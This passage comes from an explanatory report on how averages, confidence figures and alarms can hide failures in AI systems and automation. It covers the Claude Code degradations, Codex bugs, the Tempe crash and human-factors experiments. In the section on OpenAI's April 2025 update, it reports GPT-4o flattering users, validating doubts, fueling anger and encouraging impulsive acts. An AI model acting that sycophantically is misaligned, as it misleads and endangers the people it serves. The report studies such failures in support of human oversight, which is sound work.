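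Together, the three looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and at first neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) attributes this partly to employees using different builds from customers. Employees' experience was therefore a poor guide to that of other users. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss from the instruction to be brief. Engineers later removed the prompt's lines one by one while running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

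The idle-session bug suggests an easy way to choose slices. When a change applies only to some cases, the condition in the code defines the slice, and engineers can measure those cases separately as soon as the change is released. The change behind this bug applied only to idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, so an overall average would have diluted their failures. Engineers could have tracked these sessions separately without having to guess that they might behave differently.

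### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing a new version of its model. Its own evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test that tracked a small number of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the new version based on the evaluations and the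 A/B test, despite the testers' reports.

Breaking the A/B results down into subgroups would probably not have changed the decision, because people tend to like agreeable answers and flattery can raise ratings in most subgroups at once. OpenAI had also started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training, so the model had learned partly from the same kind of approval that the test measured. The release process needed a separate measurement of sycophancy, and the testers' unease was the best available hint that it lacked one.

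The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI does not report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Stopping every release over a vague doubt could delay good updates. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the A/B test looks good. A less drastic response would be to show testers' objections next to the averages and turn each one into a specific test before release. In this case, someone could have written prompts that invite flattery and compared the old and new models' answers.

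### When the mix of cases changes

An overall average depends on the success rate in each slice and on how many cases come from each. In this made-up record, an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month:

| Task type | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 480 of 500 (96%) | 736 of 800 (92%) |
| Hard | 400 of 500 (80%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| All | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |

The agent got worse at both simple and hard tasks, but the average stayed at 88% because the share of simple tasks rose from half to four-fifths. The failure itself can cause such a shift. If people stop giving the agent hard tasks because it keeps failing at them, the average recovers although the agent has not improved.

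In Simpson's paradox, a relationship in the combined data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) illustrates it with artificial data on a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found a related effect in language models that researchers had trained to be less biased about one attribute. The pooled results showed no harm to the models' treatment of other attributes, but separating the test questions by context revealed significantly worse results on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

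One remedy is to calculate every month's average with the same task mix. With January's half-and-half mix, February's average is 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 72% = 82%, so the six-point drop becomes visible. But a fixed mix goes out of date and leaves out new types of task, so the fixed-mix and actual-mix averages are both worth showing. If they diverge, the mix has changed and the supervisor should look at the slices.

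A benchmark's mix of questions is fixed, but it can be lopsided. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tested 36 models on 19 benchmarks and measured how evenly each model's performance was spread over the benchmark's subject areas. They then removed very similar questions, mostly from the uneven benchmarks. Scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, shifted substantially, while scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed fairly stable. If a team monitors a production system with a benchmark like PubMedQA, the score partly reflects which questions the benchmark's makers chose.

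### Measures to show beside the average

The most direct addition to an average is the success rate of the worst slice, shown with its number of cases because rates in small slices vary more by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 90%, a slice of 20 tasks will score 80% or lower about 13% of the time, so six or seven of 50 such slices would look that bad each week with nothing wrong. The worst slice is also not always the most urgent. A 10-point drop across half the traffic causes about 20 times as many extra failures as a 30-point drop in 0.8% of it. Sorting slices by the number of extra failures, as well as by rate, makes the larger problem easier to see.

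Averages smooth out occasional stalls, as *LatencyPrism* (2026) notes in its account of monitoring language model servers. For waiting times, engineers often use percentiles instead, such as the 99th percentile, which is the time within which 99% of requests finish. But percentiles can also hide stalls. If requests normally take one second and 0.8% of them start to take 20 seconds, the average rises to only 1.15 seconds and the 99th percentile doesn't change. A stricter cutoff, such as the 99.9th percentile, jumps to 20 seconds, but it needs far more data to be steady. A pause in the middle of a long answer may not show up in any of these figures, because they time the whole request. To get a percentile for ten servers together, a display has to combine their underlying times rather than average their separate percentiles.

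Slices and percentiles don't show whether the same people keep getting the bad results. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 0.8% of the requests, 400 in all, go to the wrong server. If the errors fall at random, about 330 users get at least one, and most of them get only one. If routing is perfectly sticky, so that each user's requests all go to the same server, eight users have every request misrouted. The average is the same in both cases, but those eight would have good reason to think the product was broken. Counting the users whose success rate has fallen below some limit would reveal them. This requires linking requests to individuals, which reduces their privacy, and it works poorly for people who send only a few requests. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*, a notice on the company's public status page, at least cautions that the page's availability figures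 combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that individual customers may see something different.

A success rate also depends on how the display treats tasks that have no result. If 850 of 1,000 tasks succeed, 50 fail and 100 never report back, the success rate is 94% when the missing tasks are left out and 85% when they are counted as failures. The true rate is between 85% and 95%, so the display should show the number of missing results next to the rate. Agents that stop halfway without an error widen this range because they add to the missing results.

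Missing data can also create the appearance of a decline. During the Claude Code trouble in 2026, InfoQ reports, a user named Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of recorded model thinking. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a recent change had hidden the thinking from users without reducing it. The stored logs no longer contained the text, which had probably skewed the analysis. Claude Code had gotten worse that spring, so the complaint had merit even if one of its measurements was misleading.

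### Complaints as a signal

In both Anthropic incidents, users noticed the problem before it appeared in the company's measurements. Something similar happened with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in the fall of 2025. Public complaints were increasing, but the Codex team saw nothing wrong in its own use or in its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace each report to the hardware that had handled the conversation. The team also moved all OpenAI employees onto the same setup as customers, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

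The team also tested each type of hardware separately. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and user retention data gave this some support, so OpenAI removed those machines. Reports of answers that switched language mid-sentence led engineers to a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large cause for the complaints.

A complaint is much more useful when it is recorded with the server, software version and settings involved, because these identify the slice of data to check. Counts of complaints are harder to interpret. They can rise because of publicity, and they omit people who quit without complaining. They may also fail to reveal a fault at all if users enjoy it, as many apparently did with the flattering version of GPT-4o at first.

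### Chance findings and slices nobody knows about

Checking many slices produces some alarming results by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a way to filter these out. In one test, a model had to find codes in a set of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. It got 65% wrong when the path from a project to its code took three lookups, but only 7.5% when it took one. To see whether luck could explain such a difference, the researchers shuffle the path labels, "long" and "short", among the questions many times and record how large a difference appears each time. They then check any pattern that stands out on a second set of questions not used to find it.

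This reduces false findings but does not eliminate them. In a simulation with 41 candidate properties and no real patterns, at least one false pattern passed the first check 23% of the time and both checks 8.5% of the time. A long-established statistical correction let one through only 1.4% of the time. Missed patterns are the larger problem. With samples of 115 to 160 questions, the method confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points in fewer than one in ten simulations. A small audit that finds no bad slices is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

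Statistics cannot help with a category that nobody has recorded. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that methods that search existing categories work only if the right ones are in the data. The Codex investigation had that problem. Its analysis of which users came back included the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan, but not how users had installed their programming libraries.

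From October 1, 2025, OpenAI's Codex deleted certain settings before running other programs, as a security measure. Most users never noticed. For some, especially those doing heavy numerical work, the programs could no longer find their fast math libraries and used slow ones instead. The programs still gave correct answers, so there was no error to count. OpenAI had not found this problem when it published its investigation on October 31. In January 2026, a user, johnzfitch, identified the cause and reported it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user's own account, reports a test calculation that took 2.71 seconds before the fix and 0.24 seconds after it. OpenAI thanked the user for the investigation in the repaired version's release notes.

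*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have caught if someone had installed it. The Codex bug was of the second kind, since printing the settings from inside Codex was enough to expose it. So was the misrouting at Anthropic, provided the company kept a record of which server handled each request. Bajaj collected 36 verifiable public incidents and classified 53% of them as silent. They come from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own reports, so they cannot include silent failures that nobody found. Naming the missing check is also much easier after a failure than before it.

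Software can help search for unknown slices by grouping similar errors and asking a person whether they share a pattern. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model that classifies toxic comments. On several slices, the best methods reached competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the labels marking which comments belong to the slice. Because people had defined these slices in advance, the experiment shows that the approach saves labeling work but only suggests that it would find new slices.

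A person who reads complete cases can notice problems outside the existing categories, but reading cases at random is a slow way to find a rare fault. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a random sample of 100 cases has only a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. That request might have succeeded anyway, and if it failed, it would be mixed in with about ten ordinary failures. Reading cases that users complained about is a better use of the same hours, as long as reviewers also read some random cases to catch problems that nobody reports.

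## Showing how uncertain the system is

Even a well-chosen measurement can be a guess, and a supervisor needs to know when it is. On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had kept changing its classification of the pedestrian for more than four seconds, but the safety driver supervising the car got no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

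### What the software recorded in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was traveling at about 44 mph on a lit road. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified the pedestrian and what path it predicted:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
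| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
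| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed the classification, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. The pedestrian was walking toward the car's lane the whole time, but the software kept starting over and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened.

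By then the car could not avoid the collision within the software's braking limit. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car maneuver violently. It expected the driver to take over during that second, but the alert sounded only when the delay ended. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. A tablet on the dashboard had been showing the route and the car's movement, and the software had reported no faults during the trip.

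From six seconds until about one second before the crash, the driver looked down toward a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

A warning about the unstable classification could have come in time. At the braking rate Tempe police calculated for that car and road, the car needed about 73 feet to stop. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react, it would travel roughly another 98 feet, for a total of about 170. The car was about 240 feet away when the classification began to switch back and forth. But the warning would have had to be a sound, since a driver looking at a phone would probably miss a new symbol on the tablet. It would also have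 had to be fairly rare. If unstable classifications of signs and parked cars kept setting it off, drivers would learn to ignore it. This is one argument for graded alarms, which use a mild signal for doubt and a stronger one for danger.

### Where an uncertainty figure comes from

The switching labels were a crude sign of uncertainty. Most displays need a figure that the system calculates on purpose. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies three main ways to get one for language models.

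A designer can estimate uncertainty from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token as it writes. In the display that Villavicencio and colleagues built, a word's uncertainty is one minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For instance, if a word has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%, the mean is the cube root of 0.36, or about 71%, and the display marks the word as 29% uncertain. This method takes almost no extra computation, but it partly measures doubt about wording. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model might split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" without any doubt about the fact.

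Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the system the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. If seven out of ten do, the confidence is 70%. This avoids the problem with wording, but taking ten samples at each step of a 50-step task requires 500 generations. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be repeated at all because each repetition would send another one.

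Asking the model how confident it is takes the least computation, about one extra line of output per step. But the answer comes from the same model that may have made the mistake, and its stated confidence is often too high. Whichever method a designer chooses, someone has to check the results against real outcomes before they can be read as the probability that an answer is right.

### Checking calibration

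Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 steps, and a review finds that 820 were correct. The accuracy is 82%, so the agent is overconfident by eight percentage points. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because with a true accuracy of 90%, it would typically move the count by only nine or ten steps. The display implied 100 errors and there were 180, though eight points may sound small to a supervisor.

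The review should cover the other confidence levels too. Here is an invented example with 2,000 steps:

| Stated confidence | Steps | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 820 | 82% | 8 points too high |
| 70% | 600 | 450 | 75% | 5 points too low |
| 50% | 400 | 220 | 55% | 5 points too low |

The average confidence is 76% and the average accuracy is 74.5%, so a comparison of averages makes the agent look almost perfect. The usual measure, called expected calibration error, ignores the direction of each gap and weights it by the number of steps:

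(1,000 × 8 + 600 × 5 + 400 × 5) / 2,000 = 6.5 points

A confidence figure can be well calibrated without being useful. An agent that is right 74.5% of the time could mark every step "74.5% confident". It would be perfectly calibrated, but the supervisor could not tell which steps to check. A separate measure, AUROC, measures how well confidence distinguishes correct steps from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

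Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. If steps marked 90% are right 82% of the time, the display can show 82% instead. In a test on 300 question-answering runs, Lin and colleagues found that corrections based on 25 runs with known outcomes improved calibration about three-quarters of the time, and corrections based on 200 runs almost always did. But relabeling doesn't change how the steps rank, so it doesn't help the supervisor tell good steps from bad ones.

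### Why confident steps can add up to a doubtful run

A supervisor who sees "99%" next to every step of a task will probably feel comfortable about the whole task. If there are fifty steps and they are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step has about an 8% chance of getting through fifty steps without an error. To have a 90% chance, it needs to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step.

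Real steps are not independent, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the product of the step confidences. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. The confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated at 50%, and multiplying gives 25%. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero.

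In practice, the formula may underestimate an agent's chance of success. Lin and colleagues tested this with an agent doing simulated household tasks, counting a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all would be correct, but the actual rate was 62%. Errors tended to fall in the same runs, so more runs had none. Agents can also recover from some errors, so a wrong step does not always ruin a task.

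Overconfidence has the opposite effect, and it can be much larger. If the display shows 99% confidence per step but the true success rate is 97%, the implied chance of fifty correct steps is 61%, while the actual chance is 22%. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer four questions in a row, calibration errors of 16 to 20 points on single answers grew to between 36 and 53 points when they multiplied the confidences. It is therefore better to estimate the probability that the whole run succeeds directly and check that estimate against completed runs.

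### How well agents' estimates predict failure

Lin and colleagues asked agents after every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. Their longest test used the household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps and two small open-weight models. The forecast errors below compare the average forecast at a given step with the eventual success rate of the runs that reached that step.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
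|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Successful runs | 51% | 32% |
| Forecast error, steps 1–10 | 12 points too low | 30 points too high |
| Forecast error, steps 41–50 | 42 points too high | 83 points too high |
| AUROC of the agent's forecast | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the step count alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A count of the steps so far predicted failure much better than the agents did. Successful runs usually finished early, so a run that was still going at step 45 was likely to fail, but the agents' forecasts did not reflect this. With Llama, runs with higher forecasts were actually more likely to fail. Recalibrating its forecasts removed almost all of the calibration error, but only by making them all nearly the same, about 11%.

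The results were less one-sided on shorter tasks, in which agents looked up facts to answer 300 questions. Stated confidence was nominally slightly better than the step count at ranking good runs above bad ones. But the forecasts of an older Qwen model went from 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, answered more questions correctly but was still overconfident throughout, by about 25 points in the early steps and 61 in the late ones, although the late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. The long-task results came from two small models, so they may not hold for the strongest current agents. Still, every setup showed overconfidence late in runs, when a supervisor most needs to be warned of failure.

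Signals from inside the model do somewhat better than stated confidence did on the household tasks. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, combined 14 such signals, mostly based on token probabilities, to detect failed runs by agents that write code to operate simulated apps. The best AUROC, for one agent, was 0.73. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that catches half of the failed runs would also flag about a fifth of the successful ones. About 31% of that agent's runs failed, so a little over half of the flagged runs would be failures. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which runs to read first, but they don't reliably show whether a particular run failed.

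The signals were much worse at showing where to step in. Li and colleagues took 1,864 runs on three benchmarks, inserted an automatic correction at each step in turn, and let the agent continue to the end, about 82,000 times in all. For one kind of correction, a warning about common mistakes, they compared each signal's ranking of the steps with how much the warning helped at each one. Even the best signal had a typical correlation of only 0.15. Corrections could also do harm. On the app tasks, inserting the most disruptive kind at a random step caused up to 14% of one model's successful runs to fail, and up to 32% of the other's.

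The corrections came from software, so a careful person might do less damage, but the result is still a good reason not to interrupt an agent every time one step looks uncertain. Li and colleagues also used these outcomes to train a monitor that limits how often it disturbs successful runs. The monitor raised task scores by 7.8 points on average.

### Experiments with pilots and drivers

Even an accurate confidence figure is useful only if it changes what the supervisor does. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other 15 also saw its current confidence, continually updated. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

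The pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. Both groups had information about reliability, so the benefit seems to come from knowing when to trust the network, which an overall figure cannot show.

In a driving simulator experiment, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers an icon of a confused face with open palms when the automation was uncertain. Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020) report in *Feeling Uncertain* that the icon improved drivers' understanding of the situation, their acceptance of the system, and safety, measured as the time left before a collision.

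Helldin and colleagues (2013) gave some of their 59 drivers a row of seven bars, like the signal strength on a phone, that filled up as the automation became more confident. These drivers spent more time looking away from the road than drivers without the bars, yet they took over faster when they had to. That is a good result if the bars are accurate, but if they are full while the automation is making a mistake, drivers could be looking away when they need to take over.

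Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, measured the display's drawbacks as well as its benefits. Their 34 volunteers sat in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and searched for targets on a tablet. Every driver experienced four levels of fog, but only one group saw an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. The screen also flashed red for half a second each time the heartbeat sped up. After about 20 minutes, the car asked the driver to take over, with seven seconds left before a collision.

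The drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely and adjusted how much they watched the road to the level of uncertainty. But they reported a significantly higher workload and did worse at the search task. The worse search performance is partly intended, since a driver in thick fog should be searching less and watching the road more. The extra workload is a drawback, because it comes from having one more thing to look at.

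A later display by the same group used peripheral vision, plus vibration for the highest level of uncertainty. Krüger and colleagues report that it led to a lower workload and better takeovers than the display that drivers had to look at directly. Krüger and colleagues themselves tested a vibrating belt on 14 drivers. It buzzed on the side from which another car was approaching, and the buzz swept back and forth when the sensors could not tell which lane the car was in. The drivers understood the signal and used it when they could not see well. In Tempe, the driver would have been more likely to notice a signal that could be felt than anything on the tablet.

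These results are encouraging, but the uncertainty shown on the screen was not always realistic. In the experiment by Kunze and colleagues, the heartbeat followed the simulated fog exactly. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty and would sometimes get it wrong.

### Uncertainty marks in a language model's answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested real uncertainty estimates from a language model. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. They were divided into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw, respectively, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and red shading on uncertain words.

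| | No figures | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | 24.7% | no significant change |

None of the three formats made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made them agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in criterion with little or no gain in sensitivity. Perhaps marking a few words in red makes the rest of the answer look checked.

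The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it led them to check less. Only 32% clicked on a link for a given question, compared with 56% in the group without figures. They were still somewhat selective, searching the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. But they ended up no more accurate than people who had checked more, so at best they saved some effort.

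The experiment does not prove that word-level marking is a bad idea in general. The formats differed in both how they calculated uncertainty and how they displayed it, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. GPT-4o mini was also a small model from 2024, and Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that accuracy did not improve partly because the figures were overconfident. A better-calibrated model might have helped people more.

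A pilot in the flight simulator can notice that a response to ice is failing and try something else, but the people answering medical questions could discover their errors only by using the links and the search box. Most supervisors of AI agents are probably closer to the second situation. A team that adds confidence figures to a display should therefore test whether its supervisors catch more errors, because higher trust or fewer searches could mean either that the display works or that it has made people complacent.

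### Using the figure to decide what to check

It also helps to connect the figure to a decision. A check is worth making if

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss prevented > cost of the check

Suppose an agent is 95% confident about an $80 refund, its confidence is well calibrated, and a reviewer catches 80% of wrong refunds. A check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $80 = $3.20 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs $2. If the same agent is only 70% confident that it is opening the right file, a check probably isn't worthwhile, because the agent can close the file and open another. Lin and colleagues make a similar comparison between opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person. A display that sorts steps by confidence alone, with the least confident first, would list the file above the refund.

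### Errors the system is sure about

A confidence display cannot reveal errors to which the system assigns high confidence, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. If an agent marks 1,000 steps as 99% confident and 990 are right, its calibration is perfect, but the ten errors look the same on the display as the 990 correct steps. A supervisor who reviews only steps marked below 90% will miss all ten.

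Confident errors were common in the agents that Lin and colleagues tested on household tasks. At the step where a run first went wrong, both models were on average about 85% confident in their actions. Only 10% of the runs that went wrong succeeded with one model, and 8% with the other. The agents often got back to where they had been, but by then they had used up too many of their 50 steps. Asking the model several times doesn't solve the problem, because it may give the same wrong answer each time.

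A system can also fail because its designers left the correct option out of those it considers. Uber's software could classify an object as a pedestrian, but its design did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Calculating more carefully how likely the object was to be a car or a bicycle would not have fixed that. A confidence figure for the predicted path would not have helped either, if the software had only considered paths along the lane.

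Finding these errors takes a check that does not depend on the system's own estimate, such as the billing record for a refund. Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes could have provided one in the Tempe car, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 even if the driver had done nothing.

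## Setting alarm thresholds that operators will believe

A confidence figure or a gauge of remaining margin helps only if the supervisor looks at it. An alarm can reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, but its designer has to choose how much evidence of trouble should trigger it. The alarm will miss real faults if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, most alarms will be false and operators may stop responding.

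### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose a monitor gives every run of an AI agent a suspicion score based on retries, tool errors and elapsed time. Faulty runs score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some normal runs have many retries or errors and some faulty runs have few. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold. This threshold corresponds to a human observer's criterion in signal detection theory.

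To put numbers on this, assume that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and measure the threshold t in standard deviations above the average for normal runs. If d′ is the monitor's sensitivity, then

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Moving t only trades one kind of error for the other, and it takes a detector with a larger d′ to reduce both at once.

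### The chance that an alarm is true

Operators rarely know an alarm's hit rate or false alarm rate. They learn from experience how often an alarm turns out to be true, as Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out. That also depends on the base rate of faults, b. If H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

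chance that an alarm is true = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

Suppose one run in 1,000 has a serious fault, and an alarm detects 95% of faults but also sounds for 5% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs, it would sound for 95 of the 100 faulty runs and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms would be true. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% and the alarm still detected 95% of faults, there would be about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be true.

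In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) concluded that even a sensitive warning system in a car, with a low false alarm rate, would give mostly false warnings because collisions are so rare.

Getting from a 5% false alarm rate to 0.1% takes more than a change of setting. The table shows what happens in the same 100,000 runs:

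| Detector's d′ | Threshold | Faults detected, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 1.64 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 3.29 | 2.33 | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 3.29 | 3.09 | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| 4.74 | 3.09 | 95 | 100 | 49% |

With the original detector, the higher threshold misses 42 faults instead of five. Keeping the 95% hit rate requires a much better detector.

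The 1.9% in the first row is also an average over strong and weak alarms. Faulty and normal runs are equally likely to produce a score right at that row's threshold, so an alarm that barely goes off has only a one in 1,000 chance of being true, the same as the base rate.

Air traffic controllers work daily with alarms that are often false or unnecessary. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) examined how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. They estimated that in the centers handling cruising aircraft, 62% of conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are getting too close, were nuisances, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes an extreme case in upper airspace over West Africa, where expert reviewers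 judged 313 of the 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people stop responding to an alarm because it has often been false. Manzey and colleagues measured it with 56 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers between groups so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students knew these figures but could not check individual alarms.

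By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly every one.

Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. The students gained two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, so when most alarms were false, ignoring them all earned the most points. A real fault usually costs far more than an unnecessary response. If a response costs $20 and catching a fault saves $5,000, responding to an alarm that is true 1.9% of the time saves about $93 on average, well above the $20 cost. A designer can therefore have good reasons to set a low threshold,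 but operators who have just dealt with 50 false alarms may disagree.

### Compliance and reliance

In 2001, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means doing other work while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make an alarm less informative, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less informative.

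Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. There were 80 trials, half of them with a failure. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that made 32 errors of a single kind:

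| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to respond after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not affect compliance, as students responded to the miss-prone alarm as quickly as to the perfect one. False alarms slowed responses to true alarms about fourfold, and students with the false-alarm-prone system detected failures less well than students with no alarm at all.

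False alarms seemed to damage reliance too. Students in the false-alarm group controlled the joystick worse than those with a perfect alarm before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were already checking the gauge. But their alarm went off in 72 of the 80 trials, so checking early may just have been a sensible way to prepare for a likely alarm.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find a digit in blurred images, half of which contained one. Before each image, a red or green signal showed whether an automatic system had detected a digit. In two of the groups, green was right 90% of the time, but red was right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. Students relied on green when red was right 95% of the time, but showed no measurable reliance on it when red was right 75% of the time. In the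 other two groups, changing the accuracy of green had no significant effect on compliance with red.

In the chemical plant experiment, by contrast, students trusted the green light whenever it was right at least 86% of the time, even if 90% of their red alarms were false. The results may differ because the students had no other information, whereas people looking at a blurred image could use their own judgment. False alarms therefore seem to reduce reliance in some settings but not all. Their effect on compliance is much more consistent, at least when operators cannot tell why an alarm sounded.

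### False alarms with a visible cause

Some false alarms do little harm. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes. In two groups of 16 drivers, a collision warning sounded 17 times, but only five of the warnings were for a real threat. The other 12 coincided with a visible event for one group, such as a parking car straightening its position, and came at seemingly random moments for the other. Both types are false alarms in signal detection theory.

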